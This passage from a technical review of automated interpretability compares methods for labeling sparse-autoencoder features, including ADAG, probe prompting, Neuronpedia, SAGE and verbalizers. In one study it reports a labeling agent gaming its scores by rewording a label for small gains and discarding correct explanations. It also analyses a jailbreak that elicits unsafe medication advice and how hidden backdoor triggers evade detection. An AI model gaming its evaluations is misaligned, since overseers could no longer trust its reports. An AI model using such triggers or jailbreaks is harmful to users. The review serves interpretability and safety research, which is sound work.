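The Dallas question is probably close to a best case, because it is a standard example in the field and the instructions to the annotator mention preserving intermediate reasoning steps and keeping neighboring states. The researchers' arithmetic test is a better guide to harder cases. They ran about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers, which produced 1,885 supernodes, and a language model sorted the supernodes' names. About 65% of the names referred to tokens in the problem, such as a particular digit, and 29% described saying a number. Only 12, or less than 1%, referred to an arithmetic mechanism.

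Earlier work suggests what the labels should have picked up. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, some estimating the size of the answer and another working out its last digit. They identified the features by plotting when each one fires over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they used ordinary text examples, they too made errors, such as mistaking a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. Gemma 2 2B may not work in quite the same way, but five passages per feature would probably not have revealed how it adds.

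The scores did not reveal this failure, since a supernode called "digit tokens" can be coherent and still explain nothing about how the model adds. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on picking the feature and 70% on picking the passages.

Cheap annotation also makes it possible to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia for about $50, or five cents each. GPT-5.4 then rated each graph on qualities such as hidden intermediate concepts and competing answers. The researchers reviewed the 10 highest-rated graphs and found two interesting ones. For "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", the model predicted "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the prompt doesn't mention water. In the other graph, features for several Academy Award categories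 were active at once.

Two finds for $50 and ten reviews is a good return compared with annotating 1,000 graphs by hand. But nobody reviewed a random ten for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the ratings helped or how many interesting graphs are among the other 990. The river features may also reflect a simple association rather than planning ahead, since "North Fork" is a common river name.

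### Grouping first, then labeling the groups

A label based on passages and promoted tokens assumes that a feature's role is visible near the token where it fires. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tested this on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. Neurons also often influence tokens beyond the next one. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a token was active at an earlier position than the one from which the model predicted that token.

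ADAG replaces the passages with an attribution profile, which describes what a neuron did on the prompts under study. It has two parts. For a neuron with activation *m* on a prompt with token vectors *x₁, …, xₙ* and scores *y_j* for the likeliest next tokens, these are

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \left( x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \right)_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib} = \left( m \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m} \right)_{j}$$

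*Attr* estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and *Contrib* how much the neuron raised or lowered each possible next token. Two neurons are similar if both parts match. Arora and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity of each part, set negative values to zero, and take the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear:

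$$S = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

If either *a* or *b* is zero, so is *S*. A neuron that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it can respond to the same tokens, with *a* at 0.9, and still have no similarity, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.45. Neurons like these should be kept apart because their effects would partly cancel out if they were steered together. A standard clustering algorithm then splits the neurons into supernodes, with the researcher choosing how many. With 64 supernodes, 0.0% of the pairs within groups had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% when the researchers clustered the profiles with standard methods.

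A language model writes labels only after this step, one for a supernode's inputs and one for its effect on the output. An explainer drafts candidates, a simulator scores each one against the profile, as in Bills and colleagues' simulation test, and the highest-scoring draft becomes the label. The number of labels depends on the number of supernodes, so the work of labeling doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the graph. It still isn't trivial, because 20 drafts for each of the two labels on 64 supernodes would total 2,560.

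Arora and colleagues compared these labels with an expert's on eight supernodes that people had put together for the Dallas question. On inputs, the expert's labels averaged 0.779 and the automatic labels 0.774. On outputs, the averages were 0.648 and 0.812, and the automatic labels were at least as good on all eight supernodes. These results are encouraging, but the comparison used only one expert and eight supernodes from one circuit, and each automatic label was picked as the best of 20 drafts using the same simulator that produced these scores. That selection probably explains some of the advantage on outputs.

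Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find out why a jailbreak works. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left over, complains about "ridiculous" advice and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. The 150 variants of the prompt from an earlier study had success rates ranging from 0% to 88.5%. The researchers traced a circuit for each variant, clustered the neurons into 20 supernodes, and set each supernode to zero or doubled it while the model answered the original prompt 50 times. Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful.

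| Supernode label | Neurons | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The top two rows make a convincing explanation. A small group of neurons that responds to "pills" steers the model toward caution, and another that responds to "ridiculous" steers it away from caution. Their strength also correlated with the success rate across the variants, at −0.70 and 0.71 respectively.

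The other labels would mislead someone who relied on them. Going by its label, removing "medication safety deflection" should make the model less safe, but harmful answers fell to zero. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, although the label suggests the model would become safer. The researchers think the "urgent medication reminders" neurons mostly handle following instructions in general. Steering identified the supernodes that mattered, but only some of their labels were reliable.

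### Testing features on related prompts

Birardi's method, probe prompting, labels features by how they respond to variations of the original prompt. A language model suggests concepts that may be relevant and writes 5 to 10 new prompts with the same structure, for example replacing Texas with California. The pipeline measures each feature on every prompt and sorts features by fixed rules. If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts, the pipeline treats it as representing that word. If it peaks mostly on function words such as "is" and is in layer 7 or later, the pipeline treats it as a "say X" feature and names it after the nearby content word.

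These rules need no explainer, and anyone can check why a feature got its name. Birardi estimates that the process takes 10 to 20 minutes, compared with two hours by hand. It also fixed a poor label for a feature that Neuronpedia described as "AssemblyCulture". Probe prompting named it "(Texas) related", and the feature fires most strongly on a Texas government document.

There is little evidence for the groups themselves. On a graph about Michael Jordan, features in the same group peaked on the same token more often than features clustered by similar activations (0.425 against 0.183). But the rules sort features largely by their peak tokens, so the groups should do well on that measure. Birardi didn't test the groups by changing features inside the model. The method also failed on a French prompt because its list of function words was in English.

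Patel and colleagues' pipeline is the sensible default for a single graph, since it needs few resources and interventions supported its results on simple factual questions. ADAG suits a behavior with many prompt variants, because it groups neurons by what they do in that setting. Probe prompting is most useful for checking a particular label. Whichever pipeline produces the groups, researchers should test the explanation with steering before believing it.

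### When labeling the whole dictionary becomes cheaper

Labeling features graph by graph saves money only up to a point. Let *N* be the number of features in the dictionary, *n* the number per graph, *G* the number of graphs and *c* the cost of one label. Labeling everything costs *Nc*, and labeling each graph from scratch costs *Gnc*. Grouping costs the same either way, because it has to be done again for every prompt. The two bills are equal when

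$$G = \frac{N}{n}$$

At a tenth of a cent per feature, labeling a million features costs about $1,000, as much as labeling the features in roughly 1,700 dense graphs at about $0.60 each. This ratio is the same whatever the price per label.

| Features in the dictionary | Break-even with 60 features per graph | Break-even with 585 features per graph |
|---|---|---|
| 426,000 (16,384 for each layer of Gemma 2 2B) | 7,100 graphs | 730 graphs |
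| 1 million | 16,700 graphs | 1,700 graphs |
| 2.5 million (Birardi's cross-layer transcoder) | 41,700 graphs | 4,300 graphs |
| 30 million (the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 500,000 graphs | 51,000 graphs |

Few research projects need hundreds of dense graphs from one model, but a public service or an automated search easily could. In a 2025 review of work on attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that people had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Those covered several models, but if a tenth were dense graphs for Gemma 2 2B, labeling the features in each one from scratch would cost about as much in total as labeling the smallest dictionary in the table.

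Storing labels changes the comparison, because the same features turn up in many graphs. Even if each graph's features were a random draw from the dictionary, the number of distinct features after *G* graphs would be only

$$D = N \left[ 1 - \left( 1 - \frac{n}{N} \right)^{G} \right]$$

For a million features and 1,700 dense graphs, *D* is about 630,000, so labeling would cost $630 instead of $1,000. Real graphs overlap more than random draws. Birardi found that 25 of the 39 features in the graph for the Dallas question were also active for the same question about Oakland. If each new graph needed labels for only 36% of its features, the break-even point would rise from 1,700 graphs to about 4,800.

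That overlap is between two nearly identical questions, and most of it came from early layers. The "say Austin" features don't help with the question whose answer is Sacramento. Ameisen and colleagues also found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary probably also means less reuse.

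If labels are stored, the total cost of labeling graphs can never exceed the cost of labeling every feature at the same price. Labeling every feature is then better only if it gets a discount or if people want to search the labels. With half-price batch processing, for example, labeling all one million features would cost $500. That is the cost of labeling about 850 dense graphs without storage, or about 1,200 with storage and random overlap.

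A stored label also has to make sense outside the graph it came from. Patel and colleagues' annotator is given the prompt when it writes a label, which could bias the label toward Dallas or capitals. The simplest solution is to leave the prompt out of labeling and supply it only during grouping, where it is needed anyway. As the "AssemblyCulture" case shows, a general label can be too vague to help with a particular graph, so a researcher may want to rewrite the labels of the few features that matter most, which costs less than a cent.

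### What labeling a graph can't recover

Features don't capture all of a model's computation, and the rest, which appears in the graph as error nodes, can't be labeled. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware, with the letters scrambled into odd capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes often obscure the important circuits in other models too. Dictionary reconstructions tend to be worst on unusual prompts, which makes jailbreaks harder to study.

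Attribution graphs also don't explain why a model attends to particular parts of the text, because their attention patterns are frozen. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picks "(B) 1945". The graph connects this answer to features for text following "(b)", but even perfect labels for every node wouldn't explain why the model attended to that option. The researchers later found features that seem to mark the correct choice, but they had to investigate by hand.

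A standard graph also leaves out inactive features. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names turn them off. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Likewise, a graph of a harmful answer would leave out a refusal feature that failed to activate, which might be the most important one.

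Finally, a graph describes a single run. Lindsey and colleagues compare graphs to execution traces, which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. To support a claim about a behavior, a researcher needs graphs for many prompts, and different features may do the same job in different graphs. ADAG addresses this by clustering over a set of prompts, but its results cover only those prompts.

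## Explaining a feature when someone asks about it

On-demand labeling explains one feature at a time, when somebody asks about it, rather than a batch of features taken from a ranked list or an attribution graph. This avoids generating labels that nobody reads, but users have to wait for explanations, and a dictionary with few labels is hard to search.

### The procedure

1. A person or program sends a request that names the model, the dictionary and the feature's number.
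2. The system looks for a stored label and returns it if there is one.
3. If there isn't, it fetches passages on which the feature fires, from across its range of strengths, and some on which it doesn't.
4. An explainer writes a label, and a scorer tests it.
5. The system stores the label with its score, the date, and the names of the explainer and the scorer.

Step 3 is awkward because finding examples for one feature takes about as much computing as finding them for all. The usual solution is to run the model on the corpus once, when someone adds the dictionary, and save the best examples for each feature. For one GPT-2 dictionary, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens. A request to label a feature that never fired in that run would fail.

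The details in step 5 let the system's owner find every label from an outdated explainer and rewrite it the next time somebody asks.

The cost depends on how many different features people ask about, not on the number of requests or the size of the dictionary. Suppose a team sends 10,000 requests about 2,000 different features. At the GPT-5.6 Luna prices used earlier, labeling and scoring those features would cost about $17, compared with about $2,200 for a whole dictionary of 262,144 features. But if each label cost a dollar, the 2,000 labels would cost about as much as labeling and scoring the whole dictionary at Luna prices.

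### How Neuronpedia handles requests

Neuronpedia labels some dictionaries in bulk and also lets users request labels. It gives each feature a page with the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, the tokens it promotes, how often it fires, and a box for testing new text. The page for one GPT-2 feature has a control for requesting a label and two stored labels, each shown with the names of the method and model that produced it.

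Users can choose among several labeling methods. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes one of them, np_max-act-logits, which the site added in June 2025. The explainer gets the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, 24 tokens of text around each, the token right after each, and the ten tokens the feature most promotes. It is instructed to answer in as few words as possible. If the tokens that come right after share a pattern, it writes a "say" label, as in attribution graphs.

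The new method gave better labels for some features that the old one described badly. The old label for one Gemma feature was a mixture of locations, political words and code, and the new one was "cities". For another feature, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote "citation numbers" with the old method, although the next token was always "8", and "say 8" with the new one. Lin warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns over longer texts because it works largely from lists of tokens, but he had not found an example.

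Lin also ran the method in advance on ten layers of Gemma 2 2B transcoders, because people who open an attribution graph expect to see labels immediately. Users can request labels through the website or an API, or run the open-source code themselves. The site limits how fast each user can make requests, so researchers who need many labels do better to download its bulk exports.

Neuronpedia saves the results of text searches and steering experiments, so later visits to the same page don't need the graphics card. Without the saved results, the page would take about ten seconds longer to load, or much longer when the cards are busy. The site doesn't save one-off activation tests, because they take little computing.

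Neuronpedia stores labels automatically, so it also stores failures. One label for a Gemma 3 27B feature is the explainer's working notes, which list the tokens from the prompt and include a reminder to write a concise explanation of 3 to 20 words. The explainer apparently never wrote one. A length check before saving would have caught this failure. Scoring would catch less obvious ones, and the site offers several scoring methods, including fuzzing.

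### Labels from the feature's direction alone

A new dictionary has no saved example texts, but every feature's direction is available as soon as training ends. Several methods describe a feature from its direction, and they suit requests well because they skip step 3.

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) had a small Gemma model explain its own features. They prompted it for the meaning of the word "X" and, at an early layer, replaced the activations for "X" with the feature's direction multiplied by a scale. The model then completed a sentence beginning "The meaning of the word 'X' is". The method doesn't need a corpus or a larger explainer model.

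The result depends heavily on the scale. If it is too low, the answers contradict each other. If it is too high, they become generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". To choose a scale *s* automatically, the researchers combined two measurements:

$$q(s) = \tilde{c}(s) - \alpha \tilde{H}(s)$$

Here *c* is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the model's activations at layer 16 on the last token of the prompt, which indicates whether the signal reached that point. *H* is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer, which is low when the model is confident. The tildes mark normalized values, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Neither works well alone, since *c* keeps rising after the answers have become generic and *H* is often lowest at a scale that is too small.

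The researchers had Llama 70B judge whether these explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for half of one dictionary. The two agreed for about 51% of features when the judge considered explanations at all 32 scales, and for about 54% when it considered only the best three. They then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. Under a forgiving standard, the self-explanation was right and the Neuronpedia label wrong in 33 cases, and the reverse was true in 9. Under a strict standard, the counts were 20 and 21.

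In 35 to 39 of the 100 cases, both methods were right and the judge was wrong. If that share holds for the rest of the disagreements, the two methods actually agreed on about 70% of features. The comparison favors self-explanation, though, because GPT-3.5 wrote the Neuronpedia labels from only a few examples.

Self-explanation works worst on features that respond to spelling. One feature fires on words that begin with "Char", but the model described it as a gift, apparently by association with "charity". Asking the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it sometimes recovers the token. A low peak in *c* helps identify failures, but one feature with a high peak still got a wrong explanation, and the right cutoff varies by layer.

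Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models to do this task. They started from versions of Gemma 3 and added the direction to the activations at several positions in a fixed prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \hat{v}$$

In this formula, *h* is the activation vector at one position, *v̂* is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, *n̄* is the average length of the activation vectors at those positions, and α sets the strength. The researchers froze every layer up to the one where they added the direction and trained the later layers to produce Neuronpedia's label. They trained on up to 48,000 features, after a language model had filtered out those with unclear patterns or vague labels.

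The best version, for layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model, agreed with Neuronpedia's labels on 52% of a general set of unseen features and 56% of a set that had passed a stricter filter. Agreement was 81% for the features that the SAE's training prioritizes, which come early in the dictionary. It fell in later layers, to between 25% and 52% at layer 53. All of these test features had passed a filter, so agreement is probably lower for ordinary features.

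Without training, the same model agreed on only 1% to 3% of features, far below what Kharlapenko and colleagues got from a much smaller model. The setups differ in many ways, including that Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 32 scales per feature and inserted the direction at layer 2, while Meng and colleagues used one strength at layer 16. Training still greatly improved agreement, and 1,500 examples were enough for most of the improvement.

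The trained model also worked on a different dictionary for the same layer, with agreement of 57% to 66%, so somebody who trains a new SAE on a layer that already has a verbalizer can get labels on request right away. However, agreement with Neuronpedia is an imperfect measure of whether a label is correct. In one case that Meng and colleagues picked out, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer's was "forever". The verbalizer's label was better, since the feature consistently peaks on the word "forever".

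It is also possible to skip the explainer and read a feature from the weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate two lists of scores for feature *i*, with one score for every token the model knows:

$$r_i = W_E\, e_i, \qquad p_i = W_U^{\top}\, \mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

The vector *e_i* holds the feature's encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and *d_i* is the feature's direction. *W_E* is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors at the start of the model, *W_U* turns the final vector into scores for the next token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before *W_U*. Tokens with high values in *r_i* tend to switch the feature on, and the feature makes tokens with high values in *p_i* more likely. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the tokens with the highest values in *p_i* include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", so the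 feature hardly needs a label.

Most features are less clear. Only about a quarter of Gemma 2 features had a coherent list of promoted tokens under Liu and Deng's thresholds. The exact share depends on the thresholds, but a language model that judged the lists without seeing the classification mostly agreed with it (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In Llama 3.1 8B, the first list is informative in early layers and the second in late ones, so a tool should calculate both. Both take very little computing, which makes them good to show a user first.

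Coherent lists also describe a real effect. Liu and Deng set features with coherent lists to zero while the model was running and measured the change in the score of the token each feature most promotes. They paired each of these features with a comparable one that had no coherent list. The feature with the coherent list produced the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

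There is much less evidence for natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. Each consists of one model that translates activations into text and another that turns the text back into activations. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, passed SAE directions to the first model even though it was trained on activations, and some of the explanations matched the texts on which the feature fires. They call the experiment "super unscientific", don't know why it works, and give no measure of label quality. The explanations can also contain fabricated claims, so even a plausible one needs checking. Neuronpedia has these autoencoders for one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

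### Testing a label on new text

A label written from the direction still needs a test, and detection and fuzzing require example texts. Generative accuracy, however, can be measured without a corpus. A language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share of them that make the feature fire strongly in the model under study. In Han and colleagues' version, a sentence counts if the feature reaches at least half its highest strength in the ten strongest examples.

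In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this kind of test as a training signal. Like Meng and colleagues, they train a model to describe a direction, starting from Neuronpedia labels. The model then drafts several explanations for each new feature, another language model writes texts from each draft, and the researchers record how strongly the feature fires on those texts. They train the model to prefer the most successful draft over a plausible one that did clearly worse, and they run this procedure twice. Training takes extra computation, but the trained model needs only a feature's direction to explain it.

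They compared its generative accuracy with that of ordinary labels from Neuronpedia, at two layers of each model:

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini labels | GPT-5 labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first | 21.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 27.8% | 49.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 33.9% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
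| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 27.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 37.6% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

SAEExplainer beat the best ordinary labels by 3 to 9 points in every row. Some advantage is expected, because its training rewarded something close to what the table measures. It also did better on most of the other measures, including one of how well labels describe a feature's effect on output. Still, in most rows, about half or more of the sentences written from its labels failed. The explainer also has to have the same architecture as the target model, so each model under study needs its own explainer.

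One of its labels names the Dart programming language and its core library, while Neuronpedia's label for the same feature is about web development in general. A text based on the Dart label activated the feature more strongly than any of Neuronpedia's stored examples, and a text based on Neuronpedia's label did not activate it at all.

Han and colleagues' SAGE system tests labels when the request arrives. An explainer reads the ten passages on which the feature fires most strongly and proposes four hypotheses, including a guess about what should not activate it. After testing a hypothesis on a new sentence, the system does one of four things:

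- accept the hypothesis, if the feature fires as predicted;
- reject it, if repeated tests fail;
- revise it, if the prediction was partly right;
- keep it but try a different sentence, if the result contradicts it.

The loop ends when the system has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or runs out of turns. A reviewer can then ask for more tests before writing the final label. If several unrelated hypotheses remain, the label covers all of them. For a Gemma feature about locks in multithreaded code, SAGE also tested ordinary uses of the word, such as a man locking a door. The feature didn't respond to them, and the final label excludes them.

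Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both, on 10 random features from each of 12 layers (four layers in each of three models). Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. Predictive accuracy, a version of the simulation score, differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method. The results for any one layer are rough because each has only 10 features, but SAGE had higher generative accuracy in all 12. Each SAGE turn uses about 26,500 tokens, so the total depends mostly on how many turns a feature needs.

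Parkhamchuk and Payne found no such gain from a similar agent. They took the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, labeled with Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labeling library, and judged 19 of the labels inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about output, two were wrong, and three were hard to read. They then built an agent that could test hypotheses on new sentences, steer the model, score its own drafts and save notes. Human experts also used Neuronpedia's tools to label the same features.

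The scores below are averages over 27 features.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' 58% is a detection score, but the other two figures are averages of three tests, so the comparable figure for the experts is 68%. The experts still did clearly worse than both automated methods, and had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

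However, the experts' labels were probably more accurate than their scores suggest. One expert wrote that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Another expert worked out that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for a Delphi label that described the input. A short, broad rule is easier for a scorer to apply than a precise one with qualifications. The researchers were judging their own criteria, though, so this is only weak evidence that the careful labels were better.

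The scores also affected how the agent worked. For one feature, it spent 45 attempts rewording a label to gain two percentage points and did no further testing. In several runs it found the right explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It seldom used steering, which doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores, although the researchers estimate that about 15% of features can be understood only through their effect on the model's output.

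The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. SAGE's large gain was in generative accuracy, which Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't measure, and its gain in predicting activations was small. Repeated testing is more useful to someone who wants to know what would activate a feature than to someone who wants a label for sorting passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, which is affordable for an occasional question. Running it on 2,000 features would cost $780 to $3,400, and their results don't justify spending that much if the goal is better detection and fuzzing scores.

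### Finding a feature that has no label

On-demand labeling can explain a feature that somebody has already found, but it can't show whether a feature for flattery exists, because a search through labels covers only labeled features. If 2,000 of 262,144 features have labels, a search covers less than 1% of the dictionary, and an empty result is almost no evidence that the feature is missing.

The alternative is to run text about the concept through the model and see which features fire. Neuronpedia offers both kinds of search over 50 million features and other directions. To search a mostly unlabeled dictionary, someone could apply the ranking procedure for behaviors to a dozen short passages that contain flattery and a dozen similar ones that don't, then request labels for the few top-ranked features.

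The passages should contain flattery rather than discuss it, because a feature for the word may differ from a feature for the act. They should also vary in style and topic. Even then, the search can miss a feature that fires only in long conversations, or a concept that the dictionary splits among several features, so finding nothing doesn't show that no such feature exists.

Liu and Deng's formulas suggest a faster way to search for a concept that corresponds to a particular word. A researcher can calculate one token's scores for every feature with a single matrix multiplication, rather than calculating every token's scores for one feature. This search would find features that promote "refund" or respond to it, but not features for abstract concepts with no typical word.

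A more direct search would turn a description into a vector and look for the closest feature. The second model in a natural language autoencoder turns text into activations, and Lin and Chanin used it to convert a feature's existing label into a vector, which they compared with the feature's direction. The match was almost always very poor. They suspect a conceptual error in their approach, so a better version may be possible, but for now running example text is more reliable.

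### Delays and conflicting labels

A person who looks up one feature can wait several seconds for an explanation, but someone reading a text feature by feature can't, because many features are active on every token. The system can reduce the delay by showing the stored passages and promoted tokens immediately, labeling the strongest features first, and adding scores later. An agent that uses hundreds of thousands of tokens on one feature is better suited to questions that can wait an hour.

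Rate limits matter more for programs than for people. Neuronpedia's default limit for natural language autoencoders is 120 explanation requests per hour. Under a similar limit, labeling the roughly 585 features of a dense attribution graph one at a time would take almost five hours.

Two requests for the same feature can also produce different labels. Han and colleagues say that different language models often explain the same feature differently. For the GPT-2 feature with two stored labels on Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "explanations or reasons given for events or situations" and GPT-4o mini wrote "the term 'explanation' in various contexts". A user can test these labels with one sentence that gives a reason without using the word "explanation" and another that uses the word without giving a reason. If the feature fires on only one sentence, the label that fits that sentence is closer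 to the truth.

The simplest way to keep labels stable is to return the stored label unless someone requests a new one. If the system writes a new label, it should keep the old one, because somebody may have cited it. It also shouldn't make the new label the default without comparing both labels' scores on the same passages. Otherwise, a user who keeps requesting labels until one supports their theory would change what everybody else sees.

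Stored labels are a poor basis for judging the whole dictionary because they cover only the features people have asked about. People ask about features that look interesting or fire often, so the average score of these labels could be well above or below that of a random sample.

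## Rare and dangerous features that selective labeling can miss

Any method that labels only some features can miss a rare one that matters for safety, such as a feature that responds to a hidden trigger. A random sample will almost certainly leave it out, and priority lists and explanations on request cover only features connected to something a researcher has already noticed. Even labeling every feature may not reveal the trigger, because the dictionary may not have a feature for it.

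### The odds of drawing a rare feature

Suppose that *K* of the *N* features in a dictionary are relevant to some danger, and a researcher labels *n* features drawn at random. Each relevant feature has a chance of *n/N* of being in the sample, so it stays out with probability 1 − *n/N*. Multiplying over all *K* features gives the chance of missing every one, and the chance of drawing at least one is

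$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

The formula treats the *K* features as independent. That isn't quite right, because nobody draws the same feature twice, but the error is tiny for the numbers below. With 10 relevant features in a dictionary of 1 million, a sample of 1,000 has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Solving for *n* gives the sample needed for any given chance:

$$n \approx N\left[1 - (1 - P)^{1/K}\right]$$

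| Relevant features among 1 million | Chance that 1,000 random features include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |

A random sample of about 610 features is enough to estimate a dictionary's average label score, whatever the dictionary's size. But for a 95% chance of including even one of 10 particular features, the sample must cover about a quarter of the dictionary.

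A sample with no relevant features in it also says little about the rest. If a share *p* of the dictionary is relevant, the chance of drawing none in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of n features contains no dangerous ones, the 95% upper limit on the dangerous share of the dictionary is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 harmless labels, the limit is 0.3%, or about 3,000 dangerous features in a dictionary of a million. After 10,000 harmless labels, it is still about 300.

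A random sample is also much more likely to include one of the ten relevant features than all of them. A sample of 259,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but only about a 1 in 700,000 chance of including all ten. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that features with similar directions in Claude 3 Sonnet consistently had related meanings. For example, the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. Someone who finds one worrying feature can therefore label its nearest neighbors next, though this won't help if the danger involves several unrelated features.

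A larger dictionary doesn't improve the odds much, even though it splits topics into more features. The dictionaries in that study had one San Francisco feature at a width of 1 million, two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. Many features in the larger dictionaries never fire, and San Francisco features make up roughly one in a million of those that do, at every width.

### How a hidden trigger escapes selection

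A model might behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, and then do something harmful. Somebody may have planted the phrase in the training data, or the connection may be an accident of training. Suppose the dictionary has a feature that fires only on that phrase, which is a generous assumption.

Prioritized labeling would rank this feature near the bottom. If none of the test texts contain the phrase, the feature's average strength is zero both on texts with the behavior and on texts without it. Adding more ordinary text is unlikely to help. If the phrase occurs once in a billion tokens, a corpus of 10 million tokens has about a 1% chance of containing it. A planted trigger may be even rarer, since whoever planted it wouldn't want ordinary users to set it off.

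An attribution graph for an ordinary prompt can't contain the trigger feature, because the feature isn't active there. A researcher who happened to trace a harmful answer would have a much better chance of finding it, but pruning could still remove the feature, or the graph could contain only an error node in its place.

With on-demand labeling, people mostly ask about features that fire on the text in front of them, or search the labels that already exist. Neither would bring up an unlabeled feature that hasn't fired on any text they've looked at. Auditors of a model that had a hidden objective faced a similar problem, because they didn't know which texts to test.

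Random sampling can find a dangerous feature that nobody suspects, but the chance that the sample includes it is tiny. This is the main argument for labeling every feature. However, the standard pipeline writes labels from passages on which a feature fires, so it would also skip the feature if it had no such passages. A method that works from the feature's direction could still label it, provided the dictionary contains it.

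### Concepts without a feature

The best evidence on which concepts get features also comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The researchers gave Sonnet prompts that name a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote labels for these features, and a person judged whether any label was specifically about the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be higher, because the test would miss a feature that ranked sixth or lower or had a poor label.

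*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested which concepts get a feature, using 100 to 200 words from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common words almost always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive features, which are those that fire at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million alive features, so a concept needed to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance.

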